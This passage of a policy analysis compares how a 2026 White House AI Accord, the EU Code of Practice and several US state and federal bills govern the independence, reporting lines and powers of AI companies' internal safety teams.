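Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord a start and said the companies would do more. Trump argued that AI models are so complex that they would be very hard for outsiders to examine. The Cato Institute makes its case in more detail. It praises the flexibility of a system in which companies choose their auditors and the government does not license them. It argues that audits could reveal weak procedures before anyone is hurt, and could later help a court decide whether a company was reckless or unlucky.

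The last of these arguments seems the strongest, because executives cannot easily disown what an audit report puts on record. But the Cato Institute treats the free choice of auditor as an advantage. In Gujarat, auditors chosen and paid by industrial plants reported that the plants met pollution limits whether or not they did. An AI company might choose its auditor more honestly because its reputation is at stake, but the Accord does nothing to make it do so.

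Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. It quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

Another criticism, made in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, is that the commitments do not seem to go much further than existing ones. That is fair for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already promised to admit outside evaluators. The Accord is a bigger change for xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and for Meta, whose safety framework gives its board no stated power. Outsiders learn little from the signatures alone, because companies with strong and weak safety teams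 signed the same text.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the Center for AI Safety thinks could be the most important part. Dario Amodei had said companies would need a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, before they could discuss slowing down together. The Center suggests the Accord might serve as one, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says the meetings themselves may raise antitrust concerns and notes that private plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination.

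The law firm's caution seems justified, because an administration can decline to bring antitrust cases but cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing. The legal risk would probably be much smaller if the companies agreed on how to organise their safety teams instead of how fast to develop models, because a shared rule that the head of safety answers to the board would not limit what anyone sells.

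### What the signatories have done since

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
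| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim |

An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has standards to audit against. The dates also don't determine who will control the internal team. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had safety staff long before they signed, so they could meet the first deadline by renaming an existing team.

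OpenAI and Anthropic have taken the most visible steps, and both involve outside evaluation. Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-level access in October. In November, OpenAI announced its four assessors and presented them as part of its compliance with the Accord. Both companies also joined the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration that includes some independent testing of models. Google and Meta had not signed it when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported on it in November.

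Much less is known about the other four signatories, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI's parent company, SpaceX. All four took part in the December meeting, but none is confirmed to have set up a new internal team or hired an auditor. Meta parted with the Virtue AI group no more than three days after Zuckerberg signed. That did not necessarily break his promise, but it did not strengthen Meta's safety staff.

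Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The dispute was not about model safety, but a committee of that board is supposed to check the company's compliance with an agreement between Huang and Trump, and its members have now seen Trump take Huang's side.

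No signatory is known to have changed who appoints, pays or can remove its safety team because of the Accord.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health, safety or security. The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security asks them to divide responsibility for these risks into four roles:

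| Role | Work | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages risk | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run activities such as research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help and check the risk owners, and assess the risks | At least one executive who does not also run research or products |
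| Assurance | Tell the board or independent body whether the system is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

This is close to the three lines model, with the board above it. A safety team could still report to the chief executive under the Code, because the person in charge of monitoring is a member of executive management. The Code is instead meant to separate monitoring from research and give the board a second source of information.

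A developer that follows this division, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. Separating monitoring from research is strongly recommended but not required, and a developer with a good explanation can try to satisfy the Commission in another way.

OpenAI may not fit the Code's preferred arrangement. Since July 2026 its head of safety systems has reported to Mia Glaese, who was also vice president of research. If Glaese is the executive responsible for monitoring, OpenAI does not fit. It might fit if someone else, such as the chief compliance officer, holds that role. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* came out two months before the reorganisation, so it may not describe the present arrangement. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty when Jared Kaplan was both its chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer.

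The Code also requires management to oversee whether the people with these responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power. A developer that promised its safety team computing power and then failed to deliver it would have trouble meeting this requirement, although the Code sets no minimum share of computing power. The Code also calls for a healthy risk culture, which could include incentives and "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risks, so that their assessments are unbiased. It doesn't specify how much independence is sufficient or who should decide whether to dismiss such staff.

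The list of signatories that the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that matters here. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that its measures are adequate.

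Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is voluntary, so the Commission would fine a developer only for breaking the Act. Departing from the Code would at most be evidence of a breach. The Commission is not known to have fined anyone over how a safety team is organised.

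Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks, which describe how they allocate responsibility. They only have to publish summaries of these frameworks, and only where necessary. The AI Office may therefore know whom a safety team reports to when the public does not.

### California and New York: disclosure

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A large frontier developer is one that had annual revenue above $500 million and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company:

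- tests for catastrophic risks and reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- uses outside assessors
- sets up "internal governance practices" to make sure it follows these procedures.

The last item could include the safety team's reporting line, but the law does not require a particular one. A developer could comply by disclosing that its head of safety reports to its head of research.

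SB 53 is more useful once a company has made a specific promise. If a company's framework says that a safety officer and the chief executive decide jointly on releases, and the chief executive releases a model without consulting her, the company may have broken the law. The company can change its framework, but it must publish any important change within 30 days and give its reasons. Because only specific promises are easy to enforce, companies have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague about the safety team's role.

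The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million for each violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year earns that much in less than an hour. A 3% fine under the EU's rules would cost the same company $300 million, or about 11 days' revenue. SB 53's whistleblower protections may help an individual safety researcher more than its disclosure rules do.

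New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 and takes a similar approach. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's, and it is unconfirmed whether that duty survived. Such a duty would let outsiders know who is accountable, but it would not prevent that person from also running research.

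The Act puts a new oversight office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department's cybersecurity rules require the head of information security at those companies to report in writing to the board or an equivalent body at least once a year. The department's officials are therefore familiar with rules that require reporting above the chief executive. There is no known similar rule for AI safety teams.

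### Illinois and California: outside audits

Illinois has gone beyond disclosure with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The auditor must be independent, but SB 315 has no known provision on whom the safety team reports to.

An auditor could still help the team indirectly. Suppose a developer's published framework requires its head of safety to sign every risk report. If the audit covers compliance with that framework, the auditor could ask for the signatures and speak to the head of safety about any that are missing. If the framework gives her no role, the auditor would have no requirement of this kind to check.

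In autumn 2026 California adopted two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which according to Crowell & Moring create a process to validate AI auditors. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report their misconduct. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and given certified developers some protection in court. The legislature changed both bills before passing them, so the final laws may not include these provisions.

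Neither law is known to cover a developer's internal team. The main weakness of the White House Accord's third layer is that a company could hire an auditor who is unqualified or defers to it, and both laws could make that harder.

In a separate agreement, California's attorney general was able to demand an approval right for OpenAI's safety committee because the company had grown out of a charity, a power that does not extend to Meta or xAI. Companies incorporated outside the state might also object to a general law on who appoints the head of safety, since American courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations between a company's directors and officers. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by writing the duty as a safety rule instead of a rule of company law.

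### Can Washington displace the state laws?

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state rules on frontier AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration has tried other means of limiting state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a draft statement that a federal regulatory scheme could override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that none of these measures is a statute, and that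 the privacy group EPIC argues neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

Political pressure can succeed even without that power. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill that would have required public safety plans and let whistleblowers sue. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

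The most important proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what the state laws on frontier AI do. A rule about who can dismiss the head of safety doesn't clearly belong to any of them, so a state might still be able to pass one. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the section into a "floor", which would let stricter state laws stand, but the full text was not public at the end of the month.

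*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in which Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued for consistent national requirements. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers' argument is stronger for reporting lines than for most rules, because a developer can write different reports for Illinois and New York, but its head of safety cannot answer to a different person in each state.

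Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto by Trump. If every member voted, the Democrats would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate, so a federal law would need either Republican support or Trump's consent.

### The rules against the five tests

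Crowell & Moring says the FRONTIER Act's principles include strong corporate governance, but it is unconfirmed whether the bill would give a safety team any protection from the chief executive. Legislators could borrow the dual reporting line from US banking rules and also require the board committee to consent to a dismissal.

The table covers what each instrument does for the internal team. "None known" means that no relevant provision is confirmed.

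| Instrument | Who appoints and removes | Who sets pay and budget | What the team can see | What it can stop | Whom it can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Silent | Silent | The team checks all the controls, which implies access to them | The team must ensure that faults are fixed, but has no stated power to halt work | An independent board committee |
| EU Code (voluntary, linked to a binding law) | Preferred separation of monitoring from research and products; no rule on dismissal | Management oversees staff, money and computing power; incentives should support unbiased assessment | Adequate access to information | The company must not proceed if risks are unacceptable; no veto for the team | The board, through the assurance role; regulators |
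| SB 53, California | Disclosure of governance practices only | None known | Disclosure of how the company tests | Disclosure of how test results affect releases | Authorities and managers, with protection from retaliation |
| SB 315, Illinois | None known | None known | None known for the team; annual outside audits from 2028 | None known | Possibly the outside auditor |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | None known; they concern outside auditors | None known | None known | None known | None known |
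| RAISE Act, New York | Disclosure; a duty to name responsible staff is not confirmed | None known | Disclosure of safety procedures | None known | None known for the team; the company must report serious incidents to the state |
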